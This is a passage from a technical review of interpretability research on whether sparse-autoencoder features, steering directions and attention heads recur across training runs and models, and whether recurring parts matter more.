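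*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect ambiguity. An SAE can represent a continuously varying concept with a small group of features that together span it, or with many features that each cover a small part. If two SAEs represented the same concept in these different ways, they could have few matching features. Removing one feature from either SAE might also have little effect, because it carries only part of the concept. The failure to recur and the small individual effect would then have the same cause, and neither would mean that the concept was unimportant.

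Stable features seem less ambiguous. In their Pythia-70M SAEs, Lim and colleagues found that a stable feature and its match fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-closest candidate had a correlation of at most 0.03. The check was needed because Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical directions and never fire together. These correlations don't show whether matched features also have the same effect on the model.

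Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter" for SAE features. Although discarding every unstable feature will remove many quirks of individual runs, their subspace results suggest that it may also remove structure that all the SAEs learned but represented differently.

### A dictionary built from recurrent features

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs out of recurrent features. They pooled the features from several SAEs, dropped any whose cosine similarity with a feature already in the pool was 0.7 or more, and estimated how often each remaining feature reappeared. They filled a new dictionary with the 16,384 most recurrent features and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. With the same brief training, a dictionary that started from the least recurrent features did worse than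 one that started from random directions.

The researchers then compared the recurrent dictionary with a standard SAE on four measures from SAEBench, a set of SAE benchmarks:

| Measure | Standard SAE | Most recurrent features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing: how well a single feature identifies a concept | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic interpretation: how well explanations predict firing | 0.818 | 0.850 |
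| Spurious correlation removal: whether removing features corrects a biased classifier | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation: whether removing features disrupts one concept and spares others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The recurrent dictionary did slightly better on the two measures that only observe features and slightly worse on the two that remove them. The paper gives no error bars for these small differences, but they don't suggest that choosing features for recurrence makes interventions work better. The brief training also made some of the chosen features less recurrent. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as evidence that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction and are not just random artifacts of a particular run.

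## Whether matched features do the same thing when removed or added

Two features can point in nearly the same direction and still affect a model differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested for this by removing a feature, separately removing the matching feature found by an SAE trained with a different seed, and comparing the two changes in the model's output.

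Li worked with two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A vision encoder cuts an image into patches and updates a vector for each patch layer by layer, much as a language model does for each token.

### The output test

The test has four steps:

1. Train five SAEs from different seeds on one layer of the encoder, and sample 128 features from each.
2. Pair each sampled feature with one feature in each of the other four SAEs, using the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity between directions. This gives 2,560 pairs.
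3. Subtract the first feature's contribution (its direction times its activation) from every patch's vector, run the later layers, and record the change in the encoder's output, δ.
4. Do the same with the matched feature on the same held-out images, and record the change δ′.

The output error compares the two changes, with both sums taken over all the images:

output error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if its output error is at most 0.25. The error is 0 when the two changes are identical and 1 when removing the match does nothing. If removing the match changes the output in the same direction but by half as much, then δ′ = δ/2 and the error is (1/2)² = 0.25, so the pair just passes. If the two changes are equally large, they can differ in direction by up to 29° and still pass.

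Li ran the test in three settings:

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Matched pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Random-decoder control, of 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surrogate control, of 2,560 | not run | 0 | 1 |
| Shuffled-match control, of 1,536 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the random-decoder control, the second SAE's directions stay at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE trains. The surrogate control uses SAEs trained on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations. The shuffled-match control pairs each feature with another sampled feature's match.

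The shuffled matches rule out that all ablations damage the encoder in much the same way, but they are a weak control. The surrogate control is stricter because its SAEs are trained on data with the same covariance as the real data. Almost none of its pairs pass, which suggests that the real matches depend on more than covariance. Li did not run this control at DINOv2 layer 6, where the fewest real pairs passed.

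The pass rate depends heavily on dictionary size. Li developed the test on DINOv2 layer 11 with a dictionary of 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. With half as many features, 70% passed, which fits the earlier finding that fewer features recur in larger dictionaries.

The test measures error relative to the first feature's effect, so even features with tiny effects can pass. Passing shows that two features do the same thing, but not that what they do matters. Li found some association between passing and importance, though only for reconstruction. In all five SAEs at DINOv2 layer 6 and four of the five for SigLIP, the features that passed in all the other seeds reconstructed more variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size. At DINOv2 layer 11, this was true of only one of the five SAEs.

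A pair might also fail because the second SAE splits one feature into several. Li checked this by replacing the match with the best-fitting weighted sum of all the second SAE's features. This raised the number of passes only slightly, to 345, 1,104 and 1,852. The result complicates the idea that unstable features are different descriptions of a shared subspace. Even if two SAEs cover the same subspace, reproducing an ablation also requires the second SAE's features to activate on the right patches by the right amounts.

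### Same direction, different patches

The same comparison can be made before the later layers run, using only what the two features add at the edited layer. Suppose the first feature has a direction d of length 1 and an activation z on each patch, and its match has d′ and z′. The layer error is

Σ‖z′d′ − zd‖² / Σ‖zd‖² = (Σz² + Σz′² − 2(d·d′)Σzz′) / Σz²

Three quantities simplify this:

- c = d·d′ is the decoder cosine, the similarity between the two directions.
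- r = √(Σz′² / Σz²) is the overall strength of the match's activations relative to the first feature's.
- ρ = Σzz′ / √(Σz² Σz′²) is the cosine between the two sets of activations, which is 1 if the features fire on the same patches in the same proportions and 0 if they never fire together.

Since Σzz′ / Σz² equals rρ, the formula becomes

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Suppose a feature and its match each fire with strength 1 on 100 patches, but only 50 of those patches are the same. Then r = 1 and ρ = 0.5. With a decoder cosine of 0.99, the layer error is 1 + 1 − 0.99 = 1.01, which is slightly worse than removing nothing. Removing the match leaves half of the first feature's contribution in place and also changes 50 patches where the first feature does not fire.

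| Case | c | ρ | r | Layer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same patches, same strength | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Same patches, half the strength | 0.99 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Half the patches shared | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.01 |
| No patches shared | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Same patches and strength, less similar directions | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

The last row applies to several studies of language-model SAEs that accept a cosine of 0.7 as a match. For a given c and ρ, the lowest possible layer error is 1 − (cρ)², so an error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't reach 0.87 even if they always fire together.

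Li also showed directly that a high decoder cosine does not guarantee that two features do the same thing. In copies of the SAEs, Li kept every decoder direction but reassigned the encoder vectors, which determine when each feature fires, to different features. All 640 pairs had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed the output test.

### Predicting which pairs pass

Li compared two ways to predict the result without running the later layers. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the cosine between the two encoder vectors is at least 0.71. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25.

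| Wrong predictions, of 2,560 pairs | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |

Both rules work well. At DINOv2 layer 6, the cosine rule made 57 mistakes, compared with 304 for predicting that every pair would fail. In 53 of the 57, it rejected a pair that passed, which is the safer error for someone who wants to repeat an edit with another SAE.

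Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, so the first comparison may make it look better than it is. But on a second sample of features and new images, the layer rule still made fewer mistakes than the cosine rule, with 32 to 38 per setting compared to 58 to 63.

The later layers can still turn a small difference into a large one. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images that Li had not used to find the pair. Such cases are rare, and the layer error is about a hundred times faster to compute at DINOv2 layer 6 (0.01 seconds per pair against 1.08). Li therefore recommends screening pairs with the layer error and using the output test only for edits whose final effect matters.

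### One rotation between separately trained models

Li's SAEs all take their input from the same encoder. Separately trained models present another difficulty, because their residual streams may represent the same things with different directions. If someone rotated a model's residual stream and adjusted all the weights to match, the model could compute the same function, but an SAE trained on the original would no longer work.

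*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that models trained from different seeds differ in roughly this way. McCann used nine Pythia-70m models and several tiny transformers trained on a bracket-matching task. When McCann applied an SAE trained on one Pythia model to the others, its explained variance ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11, depending on the layer. A negative value means the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average activation.

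McCann then ran two models on the same batch of text and found the rotation R that best aligned their activations, A₁ and A₂:

R = the rotation that minimizes ‖A₂R − A₁‖

With the second model's activations rotated in this way, the first model's SAE explained 85% to 99% of their variance, without retraining.

Decoder cosine did not reveal the problem. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model, at least 99% of features in the middle layers had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. But each SAE's encoder was fitted to its own model's coordinates, so its features fired on the wrong inputs when it was applied to another model. As in Li's altered SAEs, c can be close to 1 while ρ is close to 0.

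However, McCann also found that the fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. After a random rotation, the best matches should be no better than chance, which for SAEs of this size is a cosine of about 0.18. McCann doesn't explain how independently trained SAEs could then reach 0.9. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and barely moved, since McCann drew their data from only about 65,000 tokens of text. In that case, the high cosines would be little evidence of shared features.

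Restored reconstruction is also weak evidence that the features are the same. In the bracket-matching models, the SAEs explained 94% to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation might therefore restore most of the reconstruction just by aligning the covariance.

Firing patterns are a better test, and they give a more modest result. The rotation recovers a lot of shared structure, but many features still fire differently. On Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activations on the two models rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5.

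McCann's steering experiments used unrotated vectors. The bracket-matching models shared fixed input and output weights. One vector worked equally well in models trained from other seeds, another needed about four times the strength, and a third reduced accuracy at a strength that had no effect in its own model. In the Pythia models, which shared no weights, all three vectors changed other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as their own model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence measures the size of a change, not its direction, so the result doesn't show that the vectors had the opposite effect. McCann predicts that rotating the vectors first would make them transfer, but gives no steering results for rotated vectors.

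### Steering vectors carried between language models

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested rotated steering vectors across model families. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted one rotation on 6,000 words and used it to map the vectors for 300 other words from one model to another, across 56 ordered pairs of models.

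They judged each transfer by its side effects. Steering a model towards "dog", for example, should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Across about 2,500 other words, the side effects of a rotated vector had a rank correlation with those of the receiving model's own vector of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late layers. An unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, reached 0.85 and 0.78. Rotation therefore achieved about 92% of the unrestricted map's correlation, which supports McCann's prediction even for models with different architectures.

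How well a vector transfers also depends on the text used to fit the map. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, carried directions between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and measured recovery:

recovery = (result with the carried direction − result with none) / (result with the model's own direction − result with none)

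Adding one direction to models' activations made them refuse harmless requests. Another direction was used to score candidate answers to multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, ARC and TruthfulQA, so that test involved only reading a model's activations, not changing them.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal steering | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | 15% | −66% |
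| Ordinary questions | 54% | 77% | 16% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts like those in the task | 102% | 98% | 88% |

Random directions recovered about 1% of the refusal effect, so the effect depended on the particular direction carried over. Sixteen prompts of each kind were enough to recover 102% of the effect.

The 54% is probably the better guide to how much the models have in common. A regression tends to reproduce the averages of the data it was fitted on. The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations on two kinds of prompt, so a map fitted on both kinds in both models will send one model's difference close to the other's. The higher figure is still useful in practice, because the map needs no labels from the second model.

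Poor coverage could also explain the mixed results of Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They fitted maps on web text between Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, then carried vectors that make a model answer in another language. These are the shares of the smaller model's answers that were in the target language:

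| Language | Its own vector | Vector from the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

Languages that were more common in web text transferred better. In the other direction, from the smaller model to the larger one, the transferred French vector worked 69% of the time, while the larger model's own French vector worked only 9% of the time. A high recovery can therefore mean that the receiving model's own vector was poor.

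Models may also be more alike in how they represent a concept than in how they respond when that representation is changed. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, mapped two kinds of direction for truthfulness and sentiment between three models. Directions for detecting a concept kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect, and transferred less well than the detection directions in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the loss. Still, the pattern is a reason not to infer equal effects from similar activations. Armstrong and colleagues cite a related result by Usama and Chang (2026), who found that information shared across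 models can have little causal influence on their predictions.

Some apparent transfers disappear when researchers add a control. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed (2026) transferred a direction associated with misaligned behaviour across four model families and found that it changed behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Agarwal (2026) tested 20 ordered pairs of models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that directions transferred from another model succeeded 71.0% of the time, the models' own directions 68.0% and a baseline 65.7%. These rates are too close to show much about transfer.

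The evidence on model families is also inconsistent. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), a direction from a small Llama model transferred much better to other Llama models than to Qwen models. Armstrong and colleagues found no such gap once their maps included prompts from the task, so a failure to transfer between families may come from the map rather than from a difference between the models.

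## Shared concepts in vision models: two studies with opposite answers

Two studies tested whether the parts of vision models that recur across models are also the most important. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between recurrence and importance in three models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.01 in 162 models. The studies define both recurrence and importance differently, and neither measures effects on a model's output.

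### One SAE for three models

Thasarathan and colleagues used DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. They trained one SAE on the final layers of all three. Each model has its own encoder and its own directions, but the three share a list of 6,144 features, which the researchers call concepts. Concept 500 in DINOv2 therefore corresponds to concept 500 in SigLIP by construction, and no matching step is necessary. Each training step works like this:

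1. Pick one model at random and encode its activations as a set of concept strengths.
2. Use those strengths to reconstruct the activations of all three models.
3. Add up the three reconstruction errors, and adjust the chosen model's encoder and directions to reduce the total.

To measure recurrence, they ran each model's encoder on new ImageNet images. A concept fires on an image patch when its strength passes a threshold, and it co-fires when it fires in all three models on the same patch. They used three statistics:

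- The co-fire count is the number of patches on which the concept co-fires.
- The co-fire proportion is that count divided by the number of times the concept fires in a given model.
- The firing entropy is −Σ p log p / log 3, where p is each model's share of the concept's firings. It is 1 if the concept fires equally often in all three models and 0 if it fires in only one.

The distribution of firing entropy peaked at 1, with more than 1,000 concepts there. Another cluster lay near 0.6, close to the value of 0.63 for a concept that fires equally often in two models and never in the third. A few concepts, such as DINOv2's concepts for converging perspective lines, fired almost entirely in one model.

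Their measure of importance is energy:

energy(k) = ‖(average strength of concept k) × (direction of concept k)‖²

Energy and co-fire count had a correlation of 0.63, which rose to 0.89 among concepts with at least 1,000 co-fires. The researchers concluded that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

### 162 models analysed separately

Mahner and colleagues used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they took the penultimate layer's vector for every image and calculated the similarity of every pair of images, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then approximated this table of similarities, S, with 50 non-negative dimensions:

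S ≈ WWᵀ, so the similarity of images i and j ≈ Σₖ wᵢₖwⱼₖ

A dimension is a list of loadings, one per image. A food dimension, for example, has high loadings for photographs of food, which is part of why two such photographs count as similar. The 162 models produced 8,100 dimensions. All the lists cover the same images, so the researchers could compare dimensions across any two architectures.

They scored recurrence in four steps:

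1. Pair the dimensions of two models one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest total squared cosine between loadings.
2. Shuffle the images in one model 1,000 times, repeat the matching each time, and take the 95th percentile of the results as the chance level, a.
3. Convert each squared cosine s to (s − a) / (1 − a), replacing negative values with 0.
4. Average the result over the other 161 models.

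A pair with a squared cosine of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.10 has an adjusted score of 0.33. The final scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions recur imperfectly.

They measured each dimension's importance by deleting it alone from WWᵀ and calculating how much less of the variance in S the remaining dimensions explained. The correlation between importance and recurrence was 0.01 across all dimensions, and the median within a single model was 0.08. Dimensions found in only one model contributed about as much to that model's similarity structure as widely shared ones did.

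A control with untrained networks also weakens the case for treating recurrence as a sign of importance. Dimensions from untrained networks rarely matched those of trained models, with an average score of 0.047, compared with 0.196 for trained models and 0.030 for random noise. But untrained networks compared with each other averaged 0.223. Networks can therefore share dimensions that training did not select for their usefulness, just because they process the same images through similar architectures.

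### Does joint training favour shared concepts?

Joint training favours shared concepts. Suppose an SAE is trained on three models, and one concept would reduce each model's reconstruction error by 2 units, while another would reduce one model's error by 5 and do nothing for the others. Training favours the shared concept because it reduces the total error by 6 units rather than 5, even though the specific concept matters more to its own model. The SAE is therefore less likely to learn concepts that are important but not shared, which would weaken the correlation. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that their training selects for concepts that all the models represent well.

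Crosscoders, which are joint dictionaries for language models, have a similar problem. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a bias towards shared features and tries to reduce it by reserving 10% of the dictionary for them, which leaves the rest free to specialize. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that a standard crosscoder classed many features as shared although their directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. Separately trained models can represent the same thing in different coordinates, so the low cosine isn't strong evidence that these features were wrongly classed as shared.

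Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each model and matched its directions with those of the joint SAE. Only 38% of concepts for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP had a match with a cosine above 0.5. Some of this mismatch is probably the ordinary disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds, but the researchers give no baseline for it. Matches were better for the 1,000 concepts that co-fired most, with average cosines of 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. Joint training therefore probably didn't invent the most widely shared concepts. The greater concern is that it left out important concepts that only one model has.

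It is also unclear how often a shared position in the list means a shared concept. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) applied the joint method to DINO and the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model that links pictures with captions. For each concept, the paper compared the labels of the 50 examples that activated the concept most in each encoder. The average overlap was 0.22 out of 1, and only 45.3% of concepts were active in all three encoders. Including a text encoder makes this harder than the original test, so the overlap for three image models may be higher.

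### How firing frequency affects both scores

Firing frequency offers a simpler explanation for the correlation of 0.63. A concept that fires more often has more chances to co-fire, and its average strength over all patches is also higher, which raises its energy. In these invented examples, each concept fires equally often in all three models and with the same strength whenever it fires:

| Concept | Firings in each model | Co-fires | Co-fire proportion | Firing entropy | Relative energy |
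|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, models usually agree | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Rare, models never agree | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Common, models often disagree | 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.30 | 1 | 100 |

The common concept has five times as many co-fires as the first one, although the models agree on it half as often. It also has 100 times the energy, because energy squares the average strength. Firing entropy does not distinguish the concepts, since it is 1 for all three.

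In an extreme case, a concept could fire at the same strength on every patch. It would have the highest possible co-fire count and probably very high energy, but it would not help distinguish images, and a constant could replace it.

The co-fire proportion partly corrects for frequency. Among the roughly 100 concepts with the most energy in each model, it was mostly between 50% and 80%, and declined gradually further down the ranking. Chance is unlikely to explain proportions this high. For two other models to fire on half of a concept's patches by chance, each would have to fire on about 71% of all patches (0.71² ≈ 0.5), which would be unusual in a sparse dictionary. Energy and agreement are therefore probably still linked after allowing for frequency, but the researchers report no correlation that would show how strongly.

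The higher correlation of 0.89 doesn't strengthen the case much, because it covers only concepts that are already shared. Requiring at least 1,000 co-fires excludes the concepts that recur least, including any that are important in only one model.

Mahner and colleagues' recurrence and importance scores have no such built-in link. If the approximation is at its best fit, deleting dimension k increases the squared error by ‖wₖ‖⁴. Importance then depends only on the overall size of the dimension's loadings, which does not affect the squared cosine used to measure recurrence. They also analysed each model separately, so the fitting did not favour dimensions shared by several models. Their near-zero correlation is therefore better evidence on whether recurring parts contribute more to a model's representation, at least for broad dimensions like theirs.

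### Different units

Their method could still miss a real relationship. They kept only the 50 dimensions that together best fit each model's similarities, while the joint SAE has thousands of concepts, many of which may contribute almost nothing. If recurrence mainly separates trivial parts from substantial ones, a set with few trivial parts would show little correlation.

One-to-one matching also penalizes models for dividing up the same concepts differently, for example when one model has a single dimension for animals and another has separate dimensions for mammals and birds. Unstable SAE features in GPT-2 posed a similar problem.

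The choice of layers is probably a smaller difference, since both studies used layers near the end of the network. But Thasarathan and colleagues analysed individual patches, so a concept could be a colour or texture in one corner of an image, while Mahner and colleagues used one vector per image. The sets of models also differ. The larger one includes networks trained for narrow tasks such as removing noise from images, and a dimension has to recur in many such networks to score well. Applying both methods to the same models would help separate these explanations. An easier first step would be to recalculate the joint SAE's correlation among concepts that fire equally often.

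### Reconstruction as a stand-in for causal effect

Even if the two studies agreed, they would not show whether recurring parts have larger causal effects. Energy measures a concept's contribution to reconstructing activations, and the other score measures a dimension's contribution to reconstructing similarities. A part can matter for reconstruction without affecting the output. Suppose a layer's activation is (10, 1) and the classifier's output depends only on the second number. Removing the first number eliminates 100 of the 101 units of squared length but leaves the output unchanged, while removing the second eliminates only 1 unit and could change the output. The masking experiments on GPT-2's SAE features also recorded next-token loss, so they did not rely on reconstruction alone.

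Thasarathan and colleagues' concepts would be easy to test this way, because each has a direction in every model. Researchers could subtract a concept from ViT's final layer and see whether the predicted label changes. Mahner and colleagues' dimensions are lists of image loadings, so researchers would first have to find a direction in the model's activations for each one.

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to an output test. They used the same three kinds of model but split their SAE into one dictionary shared by all three and a private dictionary for each. The shared dictionary alone explained about 54% of the variance in activations, and the private ones about 11%.

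They then trained a linear classifier on each model's activations. When they kept only the ten shared concepts that contributed most to the correct answer, the predicted class stayed the same 62% to 88% of the time. When they removed those ten, it stayed the same only 26% to 48% of the time. Shared concepts had much larger effects on predictions than private ones.

This still doesn't settle the causal question. The training loss includes a term that rewards the shared dictionary for reconstructing activations without the private ones, which pushes the most useful information into the shared dictionary. Zhu and Luo also trained the classifier themselves, so the experiment shows which concepts carry information about the class but not which ones the original models use.

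### Recurring dimensions are easier to interpret

Mahner and colleagues found a much stronger relationship between recurrence and interpretability. They chose 1,059 representative dimensions and showed raters the 64 images with the highest loadings on each, with at most one image per kind of object. The raters decided whether the images shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the dimensions that recurred least and 4% of those that recurred most. They saw a shared concept, with or without a shared appearance, in 80% of the most recurrent dimensions.

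The ratings were noisy (a typical rater agreed with the majority 67% of the time), but a check without human raters gave a similar result. The researchers predicted each dimension's loadings from WordNet, a database of relationships between word meanings. The accuracy of these predictions correlated with recurrence at 0.68, while the accuracy of predictions from simple image statistics barely correlated with it. The link between recurrence and interpretability also held at three earlier depths in the networks.

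Some of the "uninterpretable" dimensions may represent textures or other properties that are hard to recognize from a grid of photographs, rather than being noise. The raters' disagreements suggest this, because those who disagreed with a majority label of "visual" most often chose "neither".

This affects which parts of a model researchers are likely to study. Suppose a researcher examines 100 highly recurrent dimensions and 100 that barely recur, and keeps only those that people can interpret. At the rates above, the researcher would keep 96 of the first group and 22 of the second, so 81% of the dimensions kept would be highly recurrent. If the two groups were equally important on average, the 82 discarded dimensions would account for about 41% of the total importance.

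A researcher who worked only from that sample would probably overestimate how similar the models are. Early evidence for universality may have the same bias, since it came from features that people could recognize, such as curve detectors. Interpretability is also not independent evidence that recurrent dimensions matter more, because it rises with recurrence even though importance, as Mahner and colleagues measured it, does not.

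Recurrent dimensions are still worth studying first, because an explanation of one is more likely to apply to other models and because these dimensions are more relevant to biological vision. When Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions in half by recurrence, the more recurrent half predicted which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% by chance. It also better predicted neural activity in the visual cortex of macaques. But a researcher who wants to know how one model differs from others needs the dimensions that don't recur, and most of those are hard to interpret.

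## Attention heads that differ between training runs but matter more

Bali and colleagues removed attention heads from language models and recorded the rise in perplexity, whereas the two vision studies measured importance without changing a model's output. They report that in deeper layers, the heads that recur least across training runs tend to matter more than other heads in the same layer. If this is right, ranking heads by recurrence would put some important ones near the bottom.

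### The stability score

They trained 26 types of GPT-style model. Twenty-four cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and two optimizers (the algorithms that update the weights during training). They trained each of these from 50 seeds on 2 billion tokens. The other two types have 12 layers, like GPT-2 Small, and they trained each from five seeds on 9 billion tokens.

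For each type, they chose one run as the anchor and scored its heads in four steps:

1. Give the anchor and another run the same prompt, and calculate the cosine similarity between the anchor head's attention pattern and that of every head in the same layer of the other run.
2. Average each of these similarities over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which is the head's best match in that run.
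4. Do the same for all the other runs, and average the best matches.

As a formula, with A for a head's attention pattern written out as one long vector:

stability(h) = average over other runs n of [ max over heads j in the same layer of n of ( average over prompts of cos(A_h, A_j) ) ]

This is best-match pairing, so several anchor heads can share a partner.

### The dip in the middle layers

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the end. In most of the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

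An average of 0.70 may not indicate substantial agreement, because heads can reach it just by putting most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) classified 69% of the head-prompt combinations it tested in GPT-2 as having this pattern. If two heads each put 60% of their weight on the first token and the other 40% on a single token that differs between them, their cosine similarity is about 0.69. If they each put 80% on the first token, it is about 0.94.

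Short prompts also raise the score. Stability fell sharply as Bali and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall comes from how the score is calculated. The first token can only attend to itself, so that part of the attention pattern is identical in every head, and it makes up a larger share of the pattern on a short prompt. A head that always attends to the first token and a head that spreads its attention evenly have a cosine similarity of 0.68 on a 5-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token one. The paper gives no chance baseline that would correct for either effect.

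The residual stream appeared steadier than the heads, but the two scores are on different scales, so they don't show how much steadier it is. The researchers compared residual streams using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs. CKA ignores rotation, so it doesn't test whether individual directions match. The residual stream's apparent steadiness fits the finding that a rotation can align much of what separately trained models represent.

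Switching the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks. Perplexity barely changed. The 12-layer comparison isolates the optimizer's effect less well than the others because the AdamW runs also used twice the learning rate (0.0001 against 0.00005). The 8-layer runs used the same learning rate with both optimizers.

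Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 types of model with at least four layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Larger query weights can make attention more concentrated, and concentrated patterns are harder to match. For example, if two heads favour different tokens out of ten, and each puts 91% of its attention on its favourite and spreads the rest evenly, their cosine similarity is 0.02. If each puts only 28% on its favourite, the similarity is 0.71, although they still favour different tokens. AdamW may therefore have raised the stability score partly by making attention more diffuse, not only by leading different runs to learn the same heads.

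### Do the unstable heads matter more?

Bali and colleagues measured causal effect by zero-ablating the anchor's heads one at a time and recording the change in perplexity on the same 100 prompts. They then calculated the correlation within each layer between a head's stability and the rise in perplexity. A negative correlation means the less stable heads in that layer matter more.

They call these correlations "small and somewhat noisy" and plot them without giving the values. Noise is unavoidable with so few heads per layer. Even if stability and importance were unrelated, a layer with 8 heads would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.7 one time in twenty, and a layer with 16 heads would produce one beyond about ±0.5 equally often. A small correlation in a single layer is therefore almost no evidence, so the case depends on the trend across layers.

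Bali and colleagues describe that trend as negative and conclude that unstable heads become more important with depth. But if the correlation between stability and importance fell from +0.4 in early layers to 0 in late ones, the trend would also be negative, and unstable heads would never matter more than stable ones. The abstract says that unstable heads in deeper layers become more important than others in the same layer, while a summary for non-specialists on the paper's conference page limits this to "some deeper layers".

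The paper's conclusion goes further and suggests that the components most critical to performance may be the hardest to replicate. Correlations within layers can't show this, because they ignore how much damage each layer's heads do. In this invented example, the correlation is positive in the early layer and negative in the late one, as the paper's account would lead one to expect:

| Head | Layer | Stability | Rise in perplexity when ablated |
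|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early | 0.99 | 20 |
| B | Early | 0.95 | 12 |
| C | Late | 0.80 | 1 |
| D | Late | 0.60 | 3 |

Head D matters more than head C, but the most important head in the model is A, which is also the most stable. Supporting the stronger claim would require comparing effect sizes across the whole model.

More data would be easy to get. They ablated heads in one run out of 50 for most types of model. If they used each run as the anchor in turn and averaged the 50 correlations, the typical chance variation for an 8-head layer would fall from about 0.38 to roughly 0.05. They published the weights, so other researchers could do this too.

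### Are unstable heads just unique?

If the pattern is real, duplication within a layer might explain it. When a layer contains many near-copies of a head, another run is likely to have at least one, so the head gets a high stability score. The copies can also compensate when a researcher removes the head (a form of self-repair), so its measured effect is small. A head with no near-copies would be harder to match in another run, and removing it would have a larger effect. This explanation is an inference that Bali and colleagues do not test.

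Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) found in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* that they could remove a large share of a trained language model's attention heads with little loss of performance, and could reduce some layers to a single head.

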